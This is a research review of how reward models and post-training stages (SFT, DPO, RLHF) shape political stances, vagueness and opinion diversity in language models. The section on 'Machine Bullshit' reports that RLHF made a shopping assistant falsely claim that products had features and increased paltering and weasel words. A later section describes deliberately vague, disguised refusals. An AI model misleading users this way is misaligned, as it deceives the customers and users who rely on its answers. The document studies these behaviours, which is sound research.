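Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, compared the scores that reward models give to opposing political statements. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, and told it to keep the two similar in style and length. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, although these also differed in their training data.

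Human preference ratings reflect the raters' politics as well as helpfulness and tone. To reduce this subjectivity, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes on each of four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

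The table shows the gap for seven of the topics. Each number is the overall gap in the team's regression plus the regression's adjustment for that topic. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different reward scales, so the numbers are only comparable within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
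| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The widest gap in the second column is on labour unions, which is mostly a dispute about values and economic policy. If the lean only reflected facts that favour the left, climate change should stand out in that column.

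Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the left lean. The first was that the factual datasets contained political material. The team found it in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed it before training. The second was that true statements and left-leaning statements are worded similarly, for example with fewer negations. A simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words reproduced the lean on the machine-written facts, but its results showed no clear relationship to the lean on the other three datasets.

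The lean may instead come from the Pythia models' pretraining data or from the political statements themselves. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy will create jobs, while the right-leaning one is that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. In another, the left-leaning statement supports equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning one is that those rights undermine traditional values. Both left-leaning statements are worded more positively, so a reward model that favours positive wording would score them higher whatever the policy.

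Every statement in the set takes a side, so the experiment doesn't measure whether reward models favor hedging. A reward model that scores left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones could still score a neutral summary above both.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found a different political profile using Pew questions from OpinionQA. Elle had seven reward models score every answer option, converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and were a relatively poor match for groups with more extreme ideologies. Two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from OpenAssistant, appear to be among the three that favoured left-leaning statements in the earlier study.

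The conflict may come from converting scores into probabilities. Similar scores produce answers that are split almost evenly, and these most resemble the answers of the most divided groups, as in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' survey analysis. Fulay and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing matched statements, so their results are better evidence about the direction of the lean.

### Specific answers and vague ones

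*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on pairs of answers designed to differ only in how vague they are. GPT-4o rewrote each original answer twice, because comparing the original with a vaguer rewrite would mix the effect of vagueness with any other effect of rewriting. The first rewrite covered more aspects of the subject in less detail. The second made that vague version specific again, at roughly the same length. The reward models then scored the two rewrites against each other.

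Across 100 questions, four reward models gave the vaguer answer the higher score about 61% of the time. Human judges chose it much less often, in fewer than half of the pairs. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Extra training on about 1,000 examples in which the vague answer was the wrong choice cut the models' preference for vagueness by about 30 percentage points.

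These figures come from a narrow set of questions, mostly about research on language processing, where a good answer needs technical detail. Three of the researchers served as the human judges because the subject required expertise. An ordinary rater who knows little about a topic might be more impressed by a broad overview.

Vagueness is also different from neutrality. An answer about abortion can describe the strongest argument on each side in detail, and a one-sided answer can consist entirely of generalities about freedom or family. A preference for vagueness could therefore make political answers less informative without making them more balanced.

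The same study's result on structure may be more relevant to two-sided answers. When one version of an answer was more structured, for example as a list, the reward models chose it 89.5% of the time, and the human judges mostly agreed. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers was structured, human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Arguments for and against a policy fit naturally into a list, and Tam's tuned Llama model listed options even for cooking a steak. Some of the balance in tuned models' political answers might be a side effect of this preference for lists, though nobody has tested that.

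### Weasel words, paltering and empty rhetoric

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured misleading language before and after RLHF. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for the truth, and it counted four kinds. Weasel words are vague phrases that avoid a firm claim, such as "many experts say" or "it could be argued". Paltering is misleading people with true statements, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns and leaving out its high risks. Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive text with no substance. Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

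In the main experiment, the model acts as a shopping assistant, and a customer asks whether a product has a certain feature. RLHF rewarded the model for satisfying the customer. When the product information didn't mention the feature, Llama 3 8B claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% of the time afterwards. The share of answers that correctly treated the feature as unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

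Counts of uncertainty markers can mislead. In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, a Llama 2 model replied that the screen type of two of the televisions was not specified. After RLHF, it wrote that those two "could potentially deliver" better picture quality. A word count would record more hedging, even though the reply no longer said that the screen types were unspecified.

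The next table shows how much more often each kind of language appeared after RLHF, apparently in percentage points. The middle column covers advice from 100 kinds of assistant, such as financial advisers and car sellers.

| | Shopping | General advice | Political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
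| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

The political column compares Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF. Liang and colleagues also found much higher rates of weasel words in two finished assistants, with 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to political opinion prompts containing them and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's. These rates can't show what training changed because they include no measurements from before RLHF.

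Even the before-and-after result is only indirect evidence about political preferences. The replies from before RLHF already read like an assistant's, so the experiment probably measures the effect of more RLHF on an already tuned model. The team took both RLHF models from its earlier work on the shopping task. If the rewards came from that task, the rise in weasel words on political prompts carried over from selling products, and nobody had compared political answers.

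The grading is uncertain too. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the answers and agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time. But the human judges barely agreed with each other, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weasel words are especially hard to judge in political answers, because a fair summary of a debate also needs phrases like "it could be argued".

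After RLHF, the damage that paltering did to the quality of customers' purchases nearly doubled, while weasel words no longer had a clear effect. The political equivalent of paltering would be an answer that lists only true facts but leaves out those that favour one side, which a count of hedges or neutral answers would not detect.

### Truthfulness after each stage of training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, separated the effects of SFT, PPO and DPO. They fine-tuned three Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the preferred answers from about 100,000 comparisons published by Anthropic. They then trained one copy of each SFT model with PPO and another with DPO. They measured truthfulness with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA's 817 questions.

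Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and both methods. SFT caused most of the decline, so PPO and DPO started from models that were already less accurate. Human preferences may still have contributed, because the SFT data consisted of answers that Anthropic's preference data marked as better. The models also had to repeat the correct option, so a tuned model that answered in its own words could score lower without becoming less truthful.

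SFT also caused most of the loss of variety in the models' text. Li and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model's text is more predictable. On prompts designed to provoke offensive text, average perplexity across the four models fell from 6.70 to 6.29 after SFT, then to 6.08 after PPO or 6.13 after DPO.

Tuning made the models more likely to agree with stereotypes about groups of people when asked. They agreed less than 40% of the time before tuning and more than 80% of the time after PPO or DPO, with most of the increase again coming from SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users. Tuning did not make the answers more evasive, but the prompt discouraged neutral answers by asking for a yes or a no.

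These results make it harder to explain the leftward shift in tuned models as a by-product of truthfulness. Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left after training on facts, but training on ordinary preference data seems to have made Li and colleagues' models less truthful. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 improved on TruthfulQA after RLHF, which suggests that RLHF's effect on truthfulness depends on the model and the data.

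### How a biased reward reaches the tuned model

A reward model's bias affects training only if the answers it scores differ in the relevant way. During RLHF, those answers are sampled from the model being trained. If every sampled answer about immigration is two-sided, a bonus for two-sided answers raises all the scores equally and has no effect on training. Similarly, DPO can pick up a bias from a pair of answers only if the two differ in that way.

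In an invented example, if a reward model scores left-leaning answers 0.2 higher than right-leaning or two-sided ones and β is 0.1, the optimal model's odds of giving a left-leaning answer are e², or about 7.4, times the SFT model's odds. The table applies this to two SFT models.

| | Opinionated SFT model | After RLHF | Balanced SFT model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 40% | 83% | 1% | 7% |
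| Right-leaning | 40% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Two-sided | 20% | 6% | 98% | 92% |

The same bias makes the opinionated model strongly left-wing but leaves the balanced one mostly balanced. Researchers therefore can't predict a tuned model's lean from the reward model's lean unless they also know what the SFT model was writing.

Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a preference pair usually take similar stances, so DPO may have little to learn from the pairs. Neither Fulay and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues trained an assistant with the reward models they tested, so they didn't measure how much of the bias an assistant would pick up.

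### Would raters reward political evasion?

Preference training could favour balanced political answers even if most raters would rather read their own opinions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the raters are on the left and half on the right. Given a partisan answer and a balanced one, each rater picks the partisan answer 80% of the time if it comes from their own side, but only 5% of the time if it comes from the other side. When a left-leaning answer competes with a balanced one, the balanced answer gets 20% of the left's votes and 95% of the right's, or 57.5% overall. It beats right-leaning answers by the same margin, so a reward model trained on the pooled votes would score balanced answers highest.

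If 70% of the raters were on the left, the left-leaning answer would beat the balanced one with 57.5% of the votes. The same individual tastes could therefore produce a neutral model or a left-leaning one, depending on which raters the developer hired.

Raters may also change their minds about whether a neutral answer is good. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found people who had rated an identical exchange more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. One person scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 out of 100 one time and 54 another. The team suggests the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. The example comes from a set of ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such changes are.

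The closest experiment on disguised refusals is about safety. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed 480 people replies to potentially harmful requests, such as those involving offensive language or private information. Some replies refused openly. Others sounded cooperative but were deliberately vague and never mentioned a refusal. Both kinds were rated lower than full answers on helpfulness, satisfaction and similar qualities, but the drop for disguised refusals was less than half the drop for open ones.

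If raters judged political answers in the same way, their choices would reward evasion over open refusal. But Zheng and colleagues also tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge, and these often scored disguised refusals lower than any other kind. Two of the five reward models were also in Bharadwaj and colleagues' vagueness test, so a preference for vague answers to research questions may not extend to refusals. The nine assistants in the study also rarely wrote disguised refusals, which would leave RLHF few examples to reward.

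None of these studies asked raters to choose between a disguised non-answer and an open refusal on a political question. The claim that raters would prefer the disguised non-answer is inferred from results on safety requests, and the reward models' scores on those requests suggest that training might not pass on such a preference.

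## How much of the spread of human opinion survives tuning

People disagree about politics, so a model that imitates the public should give varied answers to the same question. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that a tuned OpenAI model put nearly all its probability on one option. Two 2026 experiments compared base and tuned models with the range of answers people gave. Grief-Albert and colleagues used American opinions on economics. Ziaei's *The Limits of Simulated Societies* used a survey of values in twelve countries and measured the spread after each stage of training. In both experiments, the tuned models reproduced human disagreement worse than their base models, but it is less clear which stage of training was responsible.

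### Answering as the public and describing the public

Grief-Albert and colleagues separate two tasks that earlier research often mixed up. In emulation, the model answers as a single survey participant, and the researchers tally the answers from 100 repetitions. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option.

The team used 59 four-option questions that Pew asked in September 2019. They tested how closely three base models and their tuned versions matched the answers of the general public and of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. For emulation, the models answered in free text without seeing the options. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, in steps along the four-option scale. Lower is better, and an even split between the options would score 0.582.

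| | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base models were better at emulation in all 21 comparisons (three pairs of models, seven populations). The tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Olmo 3 32B were further from the human answers than an even split would have been. Both tuned models did much better when asked to estimate percentages, and outperformed their base models. Tuning made almost no difference to estimation in the smallest pair.

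The base models' advantage partly depends on the measure. They beat an even split in 20 of the 21 cases by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation distance, which ignores how far apart the options are. Noisy answers also tend towards an even split, so noise could account for some of the base models' good scores.

However, noise wouldn't reproduce the differences between groups. The team ranked all 15 pairs of groups by how much the two groups' answers differed. The base models' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.61 to 0.75, and the tuned models' at 0.35 to 0.59. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. A tuned model playing a Democrat and then a Republican therefore exaggerates how much the two disagree, even though its answers within each group vary too little.

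The tuned models' answers to the same question also shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences with one another as the base models' answers did, even though the team sampled the tuned models at a higher temperature.

The distances in the table combine lost spread with errors in the average opinion, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from each. The base and tuned models also received different prompts. A further test on Qwen3 models of several sizes used the probabilities of the option letters instead of written answers. The base models were again closer to the public at every size, but the prompts still differed.

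### How a model can know the spread and not reproduce it

Estimation and emulation require a model to express disagreement in different ways. In estimation, the model writes the split in a single answer, so it can correctly write "70% yes, 30% no" even if it always gives its most probable answer. In emulation, the model gives each answer in a separate call, without access to its other answers, so it has to give "yes" a probability of 70% every time to reproduce that split. If it gives "yes" a probability of 99%, 100 calls will produce about 99 yeses, even though each one is a reasonable guess about one person.

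*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could vary its answers as instructed on a non-political task. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model answered A in all 200 calls. With the percentages reversed, it answered B in all 200. When asked for the distribution itself, it correctly gave 70% and 30%, so a misunderstanding of the instruction doesn't explain the identical answers.

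Raising the temperature can't realistically make GPT-4o reproduce a 70–30 split between two answers. Temperature divides the log odds between them. A 70–30 split needs log odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, but GPT-4o's were 14.75. The temperature would have to be about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2. Even at 2, the less likely answer would appear only about once in 1,600 calls.

Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions as 100 different people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The total variation distance between its answers and Pew's results was 0.46. When they instead asked GPT-4o for the whole distribution in a single request, the distance was 0.22. In a smaller test that repeated each question 50 times for the same description, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of question and description.

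A real person would also mostly repeat themselves, so repetition isn't necessarily a mistake. But each description fits many people who disagree with one another, and combining 100 descriptions didn't restore that disagreement. Descriptions of the actual Pew respondents didn't help either. Randomly varying the order of the options, the wording and the position of the description reduced the distance to 0.36, so some of the missing variety was recoverable.

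To see why training a model to give good single answers can have this effect, suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the public choose the four options on a scale.

| How the model answers | Chance of matching a random person | Wasserstein distance from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest option | 40% | 1.0 |
| At random, in the public's proportions | 30% | 0 |
| At random, all options equally likely | 25% | 0.5 |

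Always choosing the most common option is the best way to guess one person's answer, but it represents the public less accurately than the other two methods. It does worse than an even split across the options, as did the two tuned models in the emulation test.

To check whether tuning itself causes the problem, Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned version's weights, then added varying amounts of the difference back to the base model, using the same prompt throughout. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average distance from five requested distributions was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The change in prompt therefore can't explain the whole loss, though it may contribute, since the tuned model's distance was 0.540 with its usual chat prompt.

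The loss can occur without RLHF. A Mistral model whose developer describes only supervised fine-tuning had an average distance of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. Extra training alone doesn't seem to cause the loss either, since a version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on text and code, but no instruction tuning, did slightly better than the base model.

### The loss at each stage of Tulu 3

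Ziaei looked for the stage at which spread disappears. The data came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Each model read a description of one respondent, about 60 words long, and predicted that person's answer as a number. The six test questions covered the importance of family, confidence in government and in religious institutions, whether men make better political leaders, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating can be justified. For each question in each country, Ziaei calculated

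spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

and then averaged the results. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's, and 0 means that they are all the same.

The main comparison covers the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and Tulu 3, a series of tuned models that the Allen Institute for AI made from it. The final stage of tuning was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Wasserstein distances here are on the survey's own scales, so they aren't comparable with those in the economics study.

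| | Spread ratio | 95% interval | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 1.08–1.43 | 50.3% | 0.52 |
| After SFT | 0.59 | 0.46–0.71 | 51.2% | 0.71 |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 0.52–0.78 | 49.7% | 0.69 |
| Final | 0.60 | 0.48–0.73 | 50.6% | 0.69 |

The entire net loss occurred during SFT. The ratio rose slightly after DPO and fell by about as much in the final stage, but the intervals for the three tuned versions overlap so much that these small changes mean little.

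The loss was greater outside the West. The base model's ratio was about 1.2 both for the five Western countries (Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US) and for the other seven. After SFT, it fell to 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. Four of the six questions concern religion, government, women's leadership or homosexuality, topics on which these countries differ widely, so a narrower range of answers could hide a lot of real disagreement.

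### What a ratio of 0.6 means

Some of the spread that disappeared was probably noise, because the base model's answers varied more than people's. On a ten-point question, answers chosen at random have a standard deviation of 2.87. The Nigerian respondents' answers about wife-beating had a standard deviation of 1.99, so random answers would vary 1.44 times as much. The base model's predictions were also off by an average of 1.12 points, compared with 0.93 after SFT.

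But the base model's overall distribution of answers was closer to the human one than that of any other model Ziaei tested, even though it often matched answers to the wrong people. The base models in the economics study also reproduced the population better than their tuned versions did.

None of the four versions predicted individuals' answers well. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, slightly more often than any of the versions, and choosing the most common answer in each respondent's country would have been right 63.2% of the time. The accuracy figures therefore give little evidence that the models used the descriptions to tell respondents apart.

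Two people with the same description often answer differently, so a model that gives one best prediction per description can't realistically be expected to reach a ratio of 1. Ziaei estimates that a perfect predictor of the average answer for each description would have a ratio of only about 0.31. The tuned Tulu models had a ratio of about 0.6, roughly twice that, so their ratio alone doesn't show that training removed something the model should have kept. The fall from 1.22 to 0.6 is better evidence that training had an effect.

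Ordinary statistical methods also lose spread. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, predicted answers to a Taiwanese election survey. A logistic regression that used only demographic facts had a ratio of 0.38. A random forest, another standard method, had a ratio of 0.72 even though it also used each person's answers to 28 other questions. Three tuned language models had ratios of 0.67 to 0.85. Neither statistical method had gone through post-training, so a ratio below 1 can come simply from having too little information about each person.

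Another problem with Ziaei's comparison is that the prompt changed between the base model and SFT, where the whole loss appeared. The base model completed a short text that ended with "Answer", while the tuned models received chat instructions to reply exactly as the person would. The three tuned versions shared a prompt, and their results barely differed. Jang and colleagues' experiment with model weights makes it unlikely that the prompt explains the whole loss. With the prompt fixed, adding the SFT weight changes to Olmo 2 raised its average distance from 0.236 to 0.317. But that experiment tested requested distributions, such as a fair coin, rather than opinions.

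### Why the DPO result may be misleading

Ziaei set the temperature to zero for the main results, so each model always gave its most probable answer. These results therefore don't show how much more probable that answer was than the others.

Suppose an SFT model gives "agree" a probability of 55% for everyone in a group, and DPO raises this to 95%. At a temperature of 0, both versions answer "agree" every time, so DPO seems to have no effect. At a temperature of 1, the standard deviation of the answers (counting the two options as one point apart) falls from 0.50 to 0.22. Training on preference pairs can easily narrow the spread of answers in this way.

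Ziaei tested higher temperatures only on two models that had received further DPO training on survey answers, and the change made little difference. In one of these models, based on Tulu 3, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. Ziaei did not run this test on the original SFT and DPO versions of Tulu 3, so DPO could have narrowed the model's probabilities without changing its top answers.

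Jang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 after every stage of Olmo 2's training. The average distance from the requested distributions rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. DPO added about as much error as SFT. The difference in temperature is a plausible reason why Jang's study found a loss at DPO and Ziaei's did not, though the two also used different models, data and tasks.

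Further training on survey answers gives more direct evidence that preference training can narrow opinions. Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B, an already tuned model, on 100,000 examples from other questions in the survey. For DPO, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected answer was a different one from someone else. The ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.68 with SFT and to 0.62 with DPO, while accuracy rose by about 14.5 percentage points with either method. The intervals for SFT and DPO overlap, and the training runs differed in length and learning rate, so this is only weak evidence that DPO narrows answers more than SFT.

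The same DPO method lowered the ratio for Tulu 3 from 0.64 to 0.50 and raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9%. For Nigeria, the ratio was 0.11. A perfect predictor of the average answer would have had a ratio of 0.31, so this model missed differences between Nigerians that the descriptions could have revealed.

Reinforcement learning had the largest effect when Ziaei based the reward on how common each answer was among people. Qwen's spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, "yes" earns 1 point and "no" earns 0.67, so a model gets the most points by always saying yes. RLHF creates a similar incentive when the KL penalty is weak.

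The question about wife-beating shows how hard it is to tell why a model gives the same answer for everyone. The survey-trained Tulu model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, and so did GPT-4o. In Kenya, the average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ziaei suggests that preference training taught the models the socially desirable answer. But that answer was also correct for 79% of respondents, so a model trained only to predict individuals accurately might give it too.

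GPT-4o did encode some information about how people disagreed. When Ziaei asked it for a distribution of answers for each respondent and sampled from those distributions, the ratio for this question rose from 0 to 1.02. Across all six questions, the ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34, which is too much spread, and accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points. The distributions a tuned model can state are therefore useful but far from exact.

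### Different losses in two versions of Olmo 3

The stage that removes the most variety can also depend on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the 7B version of Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute tuned in several ways. The Think version reasons at length before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

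The team collected 16 answers to each prompt from each model, all at the same temperature, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The 15 sets of tasks ranged from mathematics and summaries to prompts from PRISM, which cover many contested topics. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained.

| | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
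| Instruct, all tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Think, PRISM | 25% | 22% | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | – | – | 93% |

SFT caused nearly all of the loss of diversity in Think. In Instruct, DPO removed 23 percentage points, more than a third of what remained after SFT. On 6 of the 15 task sets, including news summaries and the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, Instruct lost more diversity during DPO than during SFT.

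Karouzos and colleagues link this to the SFT data. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's data came from more sources. Instruct's SFT also started from the Think model after its SFT. Average diversity fell from 100% to 38% in Think's SFT, recovered to 62% in Instruct's SFT on the broader data, then fell again at DPO. SFT can evidently increase diversity as well as reduce it. DPO may have reduced Think's diversity so little because there was hardly any left to remove. The two versions differ in more than their data, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of sources made the difference.

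On PRISM, the results are closer to Ziaei's, with most of the loss at SFT in both versions. DPO still removed about a third of the diversity that Instruct had left after SFT. Measuring each loss as a share of the base model's diversity makes the later stages look less important, because less diversity remains when they begin.

Some of the diversity lost in tuning probably came from poor answers, since a judge model rated the final versions' answers above the base model's in more than 90% of comparisons on PRISM. On tasks with checkable answers, the team could separate a loss of wrong answers from a loss of variety among correct ones, but political opinions have no answer key that would allow this.

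Differences in meaning are also distinct from differences in stance. Two answers can support immigration for unrelated reasons, and two nearly identical paragraphs can reach opposite conclusions. In the team's separate test for contradictions, Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, despite the 78% loss of diversity, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions were different points of view or just inconsistency.

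## Tracking stances through fine-tuning and preference training

Most of the studies described so far tested models that other people had trained, so the researchers couldn't change one stage of training and keep the others fixed. For *Value Drifts* (2025, revised 2026), Bhatia and colleagues took base models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference training themselves, and measured the models' stances along the way. SFT changed the stances much more than preference training did. But the neutral answers could still have originated in preference training, because OpenAI models that had already gone through it wrote the answers in the SFT data.

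### The effect of two SFT datasets

The team used four base models: Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 billion and 8 billion. It took 550 test questions from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback with 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. The team turned statements into questions, removed any that GPT-4o didn't classify as being about values, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty.

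GPT-4o graded each answer by its stance on the topic rather than the question's wording, so answering no to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as supporting immigration. The team averaged GPT-4o's probabilities over all the answers on a topic, so a change of +0.38 in neutral answers means that the average probability of "neutral" rose by 38 percentage points. As a check, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 25,000 answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's for 93% of them.

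Each base model went through SFT on one of two public datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 instructions, mostly for everyday tasks, with answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The table shows how SFT changed the smaller Llama model's stances.

| | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: support | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: oppose |
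|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.30 | −0.43 | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| Economy and welfare | +0.66 | −0.38 | −0.28 | +0.14 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| Death penalty | +0.48 | −0.17 | −0.31 | +0.04 | −0.07 | +0.04 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.12 | −0.26 | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.03 | −0.21 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

SFT on WildChat raised neutral answers on all 11 topics in all four models, by 0.10 to 0.76. In one published example, the base model was asked whether abortion should be completely legal and free. It wrote that abortion should be legal for the first three months and illegal after that. After SFT, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal opinions, then summarised both sides.

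On immigration, neutral answers had roughly reached their peak 9% of the way through WildChat training. The team saved a copy of the model every 500 steps out of about 6,000, so this was probably the first copy they tested, and the rise may have been even faster.

The prompt also changed at this point, because the team added "Response:" to the questions for base models only. But the models trained on Alpaca went through the same change, and their neutral answers on immigration barely increased, so the difference between the two datasets' results must come from the SFT.

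Both datasets also shifted the balance of opinion on immigration toward support. The change in support minus the change in opposition was +0.14 for WildChat and +0.30 for Alpaca. A model can therefore become much more neutral and still lean further to one side when it does take a position.

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that training on Alpaca raised support because artificial instruction data tend to be overly agreeable. But support for the death penalty fell slightly in all four models, which doesn't fit this explanation well. A mild left-wing lean would explain why support rose for immigration, abortion and action on climate change but not for the death penalty. Santurkar and colleagues found such a lean in text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's answers.

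The team also had GPT-4o grade the training examples most similar to the test questions, to see what stances the models might have learned from them. In the original version of the paper, 62.8% of these examples from WildChat were neutral and 61.9% of those from Alpaca were supportive. In the revised version, 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral, and 62% of a sample of those neutral examples resembled refusals. The SFT models' stances broadly matched their data, although "neutral" here covers both two-sided answers and refusals.

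### Preference training on ordinary data

After SFT, the team trained the models further on either of two standard collections of about 61,000 preference pairs, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They compared PPO (with a reward model trained on the same pairs), DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that removes the comparison with the starting model. SimPO's loss is

−log σ( s(preferred) − s(rejected) − γ ), where s(y) = β · log π(y | x) / (length of y)

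so it rewards answers with a high average log probability per token, and asks the preferred answer to win by a margin γ.

Bhatia and colleagues report changes of −0.24 to +0.27 in support, neutral and opposing answers on three topics after training on UltraFeedback, and describe them as minimal. The next table shows only the changes in neutral answers, alongside the earlier effect of SFT on WildChat. All the figures appear to come from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

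| | SFT on WildChat | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" fairly describes the effect of preference training on answers about abortion, where it reversed less than a fifth of the increase from SFT. The word fits climate change less well, because SimPO removed almost all the neutrality that SFT had added, and PPO removed about 70% of it. Most of those answers became supportive of climate action.

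Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases during preference training, which suggests that this training isn't the main source of balanced political answers. One possible reason is that the people and models who rate answers for helpfulness dislike replies that open by disclaiming any opinion, but the team didn't test this.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to how seldom the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ in stance. They measured the distance between the stance probabilities of the two answers in each pair, and most distances were close to zero in both datasets. The answers in a pair often differed only in style or tone, so preference training on them does little to change a model's stances.

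### Pairs of answers that disagree

To test this explanation, the team created preference data in which the stances clearly differed. Qwen2.5 72B, an already tuned model, wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting an issue such as immigration and one opposing it. The supportive answer was always labeled as preferred in one version of the data, and the opposing answer in the other.

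The table shows how far the 3-billion-parameter Llama model moved towards the preferred stance, again starting from the version trained on WildChat.

| | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

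The DPO results strongly support the explanation. DPO had little effect on the model's stances with ordinary pairs but greatly changed them when the two answers in each pair disagreed. After DPO with supportive answers preferred, the model that had disclaimed any opinion on abortion began its answer by saying that, as an AI, it supported "the right to access safe, legal" care.

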